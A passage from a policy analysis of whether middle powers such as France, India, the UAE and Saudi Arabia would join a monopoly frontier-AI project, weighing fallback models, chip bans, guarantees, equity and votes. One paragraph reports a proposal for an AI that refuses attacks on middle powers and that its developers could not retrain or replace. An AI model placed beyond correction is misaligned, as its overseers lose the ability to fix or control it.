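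The ban on selling frontier chips to non-members would do more harm than the training limit. The project could not easily make an exception for chips bought only to run models, because the same chips can train them. So a state in good standing would have to run its fallback on hardware that was wearing out.

A fallback does not need to be very good to be worth keeping. Suppose the damage it prevented and the benefit it provided fell in equal proportion as it aged. With *D* = 80, a national model that costs 4 a year would be worth keeping until it was 40% as useful as at the start. A downloaded open-weight model, which costs 1 a year, would be worth keeping until it was about 10% as useful. States would therefore have reason to keep old weights, and enough machines to run them, long after training new models stopped being worthwhile.

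Hausenloy and colleagues' suggested limit of 10^24 operations would be much harder for states to accept. Mistral's 3,800 chips would exceed it in about three days, so France could keep the weights of Large 4 but could not lawfully train a replacement of the same size.

### How much dependence is too much

CNAS takes the firmest position, arguing that no country, "not even America's closest allies", will accept the dependence that comes with adopting American chips, cloud services and models together. It advises Washington to help other countries build their own AI with American technology, and to make access more predictable. The growth in sovereign AI programs supports CNAS's prediction, but governments started these programs while they could still buy foreign AI, so they have not had to choose between the two. Precedents in which states had only a foreign supplier are less favourable to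 the prediction. About 160 states use satellite navigation without a system of their own, and the UAE gave up uranium enrichment by treaty.

CNAS's own data also show that most of the resistance is modest. Three-fifths of the foreign models that governments have adapted are American. These governments want some control but are content to start from someone else's work. CNAS is probably right that few would freely choose complete dependence, but many might accept it if the only alternative were no access.

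Leicht thinks middle powers (states with some weight in the world but far less than the United States or China) should import their best AI. They should sign long-term agreements with several developers, host models for national security in their own high-security data centres, and support weaker domestic models only if this doesn't get in the way of imports. Leicht complains that France has made its civil servants use inferior tools to protect French suppliers, but thinks a company like Mistral could still be useful as a joint fallback for Europe. Under a monopoly, only the secure hosting and the joint fallback would still be possible.

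Ren Ito, chairman of the Japanese company Sakana AI, puts even more weight on having several suppliers. In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, Ito (2026) argues that leading models lose their advantage within months, so a state should be able to compare many models and switch between them. Withholding any one model would then achieve little. This is good advice in today's market, but a state with only one supplier can't switch. Ito also recommends that governments have their own experts to test foreign models. That would matter more under a monopoly, because a state that can't leave should at least know what it is getting.

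Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls for something between importing AI and independence, with enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. States would share the cost of large training runs and data centres, and each would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where it matters who operates the system. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, would be the starting point.

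A project like Noetra could probably continue under MacAskill's limit, and Japan would be a founder with access to chips. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings concedes would keep it exposed to American decisions. The plan would also be weaker if there were only one supplier of general-purpose models, because a factory couldn't switch to another.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht recommends that middle powers build their own frontier model together if American access turns out to be unreliable. In June, Leicht told Reed (2026) that every other strategy is a bet, for example that Washington will relent or that cheaper models will stay close behind. Leicht estimates that a project starting now would need about $600 billion, and that each six months of delay adds roughly $100 billion.

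A monopoly treaty would ban the frontier AI project Leicht proposes, so middle powers would have to build it, or convincingly threaten to, before signing. Leicht expects a frontier model about two years after launch at best. The project would also need American chips and coding agents. Leicht would have middle powers protect that supply by threatening to withhold the European lithography machines and Asian memory chips that American companies need. Brookings thinks such threats would cause the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. But if they never use this leverage, it is hard to see what would make the United States offer them more than metered access.

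Leicht's project would also leave most of the world with outputs only. Its core members would have votes, and other states that contributed money would get guaranteed access without full voting rights. A country like Vietnam or Kenya would depend on Europe, Canada and Australia instead of the United States.

### What a project could add to the offer

#### Supply guarantees

A guarantee of supply would ease states' worry about cut-offs if they believed it. In the fallback model with *D* = 80, a guarantee would have to reduce the chance of a cut-off from 10% to 4% before a state would stop wanting its own fallback. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends agreements that spell out when a supplier may suspend access. A project could also promise notice before a cut-off, or accept a financial penalty for breaking its commitments.

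Governments value assured access. It was the first thing they asked for after the June order. The G7's "trusted partners" formula was a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). The UAE accepted a weak promise of nuclear fuel, but it did not need to rely on that promise.

Washington's conduct since June has made a guarantee harder to believe. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It reversed its block on British testing a little over two weeks later (Butcher,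 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*), which gave Britain what it wanted but also showed that its access could change twice in a month.

#### Local hosting

States have paid more for local hosting than for any other protection. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building data centres for American companies, France runs Mistral's models on French servers, and many governments buy sovereign cloud services. Local hosting keeps data under local law, creates jobs and can give the host some leverage.

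Whether hosting protects against a cut-off depends on who runs the machines. If the provider's staff run them, as OpenAI and Oracle will in Abu Dhabi, the provider can stop the service. If the state's own staff run them, which would reassure the state most, it could go on using the model after the provider told it to stop. A monopoly project would want to prevent that, perhaps with inspectors or a remote switch, because a state that can keep the model running against orders could also try to copy the weights.

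The project could let states keep their own models for a few uses. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) suggests that armed forces, intelligence agencies and critical infrastructure probably need AI under full European control, while less sensitive users could depend on a foreign supplier if it credibly assured them of continuity and security. States would find it easier to accept an offer that let them keep their own military models, but those may be the models that the project's members most want to control.

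#### Shared custody of weights

MacAskill proposes splitting the key to the weights among the founders. This addresses the fear that one member, most likely the United States, will take the model for itself. It does much less to protect states from being cut off, because no founder could run the model alone and non-founders would have no part of the key. No government in the cases examined here has paid for an arrangement like this, so there is no direct evidence that states would value it.

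The weights of an older model would be more useful to most states than a share of a key. The project could give each state in good standing a complete copy of a model one or two generations behind its best. In the fallback model, a copy that cost 1 a year to run and gave a benefit of 18 during a cut-off would be worth 8.8 a year, more than the 6 the state lost with its own model. Many governments already adapt foreign open-weight models, so they evidently find such copies useful.

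An old frontier model may still be good at cyberattacks or at helping to make weapons, and states could remove its safeguards. To limit this risk, the project might release only models that add little to the dangers of those already public. Its members might also be reluctant to share old models because a state with a working fallback would be harder to pressure.

#### Equity

Equity addresses the worry that the project's members will keep the profits. Humain's $3 billion stake in xAI and Abu Dhabi's investments in American AI companies suggest that the Gulf states value equity even when it gives them very little say. In the fallback model, dividends of 6 units a year would make up for a lost fallback. If the project stopped paying dividends during a cut-off, which is likely in a serious dispute, they would have to be about 6.7 units a year. Owning shares does not rule out a cut-off, as Iran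 found with Eurodif, which never sent it any fuel.

Equity would probably appeal less to India and France. India's 0.9% stake might bring in a lot of money, but money would not help a ministry whose services had stopped. France has asked for European suppliers and control of sensitive data far more often than for a share of American profits.

#### Votes

Voting rights could address concerns that payments can't, such as who gets access first, what values the models learn and whether the terms will change. Uppsala University (2026) argues for this approach in a partnership of smaller countries. Members would be guaranteed access to the partnership's models and have a say in how they are trained and controlled. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers. Brookings proposes giving countries rights in proportion to their contributions and requiring a supermajority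 for major decisions, so that no single member could dominate or block decisions.

Intelsat is the best evidence that states value votes. Its members renegotiated the terms to reduce American control, though having a vote did not make France willing to rely on American rockets. Non-founders' votes in MacAskill's plan would be worth much less than votes in Intelsat, because the founders could pass major decisions without non-founders' support.

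Forethought's draft treaty, like Intelsat's first agreement, sets temporary terms. It calls for a permanent agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. This timing favours the United States. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the Americans still needed their telephone networks, but most members of the AI project would renegotiate after it had built a system that could do nearly all of their work. Those members would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI exists.

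### Willing acceptance and submission

A state will accept an offer willingly if it leaves the state at least as well off as it is now, with foreign access and a fallback. It will submit to an offer that is worse than that but better than having no access. In the fallback model, a state would willingly accept an offer worth 88 or more and submit to one worth between 16 and 88. Plain metered access is worth 82, so a state would submit to it.

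*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the most extreme form of submission, in which a middle power allies itself with the superpower it expects to win the race to superintelligence. Even if it picks the winner and the AI stays under human control, the middle power has no recourse if the winner later violates its sovereignty. MacAskill's sovereignty pledge would offer little more recourse, since the project's members would enforce it themselves.

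*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes two ways for middle powers to protect themselves. They should be prepared to turn to China if Washington denies them the AI access they need for their security, and they should press the United States to design its most advanced AI to refuse to attack them. The first would be impossible under a true monopoly. The second would bind Washington only if Americans could not retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently giving the AI a great deal of power. The paper acknowledges that this might seem insane to the US.

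In June the EU signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting the EU's access to the best American models. This was a mild example of submission, and France had at first opposed joining. Reuters reported in August that a draft State Department letter described signing as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter, but Brookings notes that the wording could cover an independent project by middle powers. Barring signatories from such a project would be a weaker form of the condition a monopoly would impose.

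States would probably divide roughly as follows.

- **States with no AI program** would mostly accept willingly. They have no fallback to lose, and equity and a treaty are better than an ordinary commercial account.
- **Close American allies** such as Britain and Australia would probably accept if they were founders. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to negotiate a framework with the US government, the AI companies and the data-centre providers, so that cutting Australia off would carry a political cost. It admits that Australia's minerals, computing and testing skills don't yet give it the leverage it needs.
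- **The UAE** would probably accept willingly if it could host computers, own equity and get terms as good as its neighbours'. Chatham House describes its alignment with Washington as a choice made from strength. It would ask for more if Saudi Arabia got more, as it reportedly has over enrichment.
- **Saudi Arabia** would probably hold out for better terms, as it did over enrichment, and then join as a paying member. It needs the chips more than it needs a large model of its own.
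- **India** might submit, but it would object to the principle. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because only some states may have nuclear weapons. It could live with a limit that its models are nowhere near, but not easily with a ban on buying chips. If China stayed outside the project, India would be much less likely to sign away the right to train.
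- **France** is the most likely of the four to refuse. It has a company that wants to sell models abroad, an army that already uses them, and a long habit of paying for independence from American systems.

France's refusal would carry more weight if the rest of Europe backed it, but MacAskill's plan would make that difficult. Germany and the Netherlands would be founding members, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Leicht warns that Washington would try to win over the members of any rival coalition one at a time. With Germany and the Netherlands already in the project, France would probably have to join as an ordinary member or keep Mistral running on old chips.

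States that submit to a monopoly project may not do so for long. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, in the Chicago Policy Review, argues that American leverage over allies will last only while the gap in ability is large and allies find the terms credible. A state that signed for lack of an alternative would have reason to keep copies of the best open weights, hold on to its chips and keep its engineers employed, so that it could leave when it got the chance. It might also be tempted to hide a training run. The project would then need more inspectors and face more disputes about cheating, which might be worse for it than giving those states a fallback in the first place.
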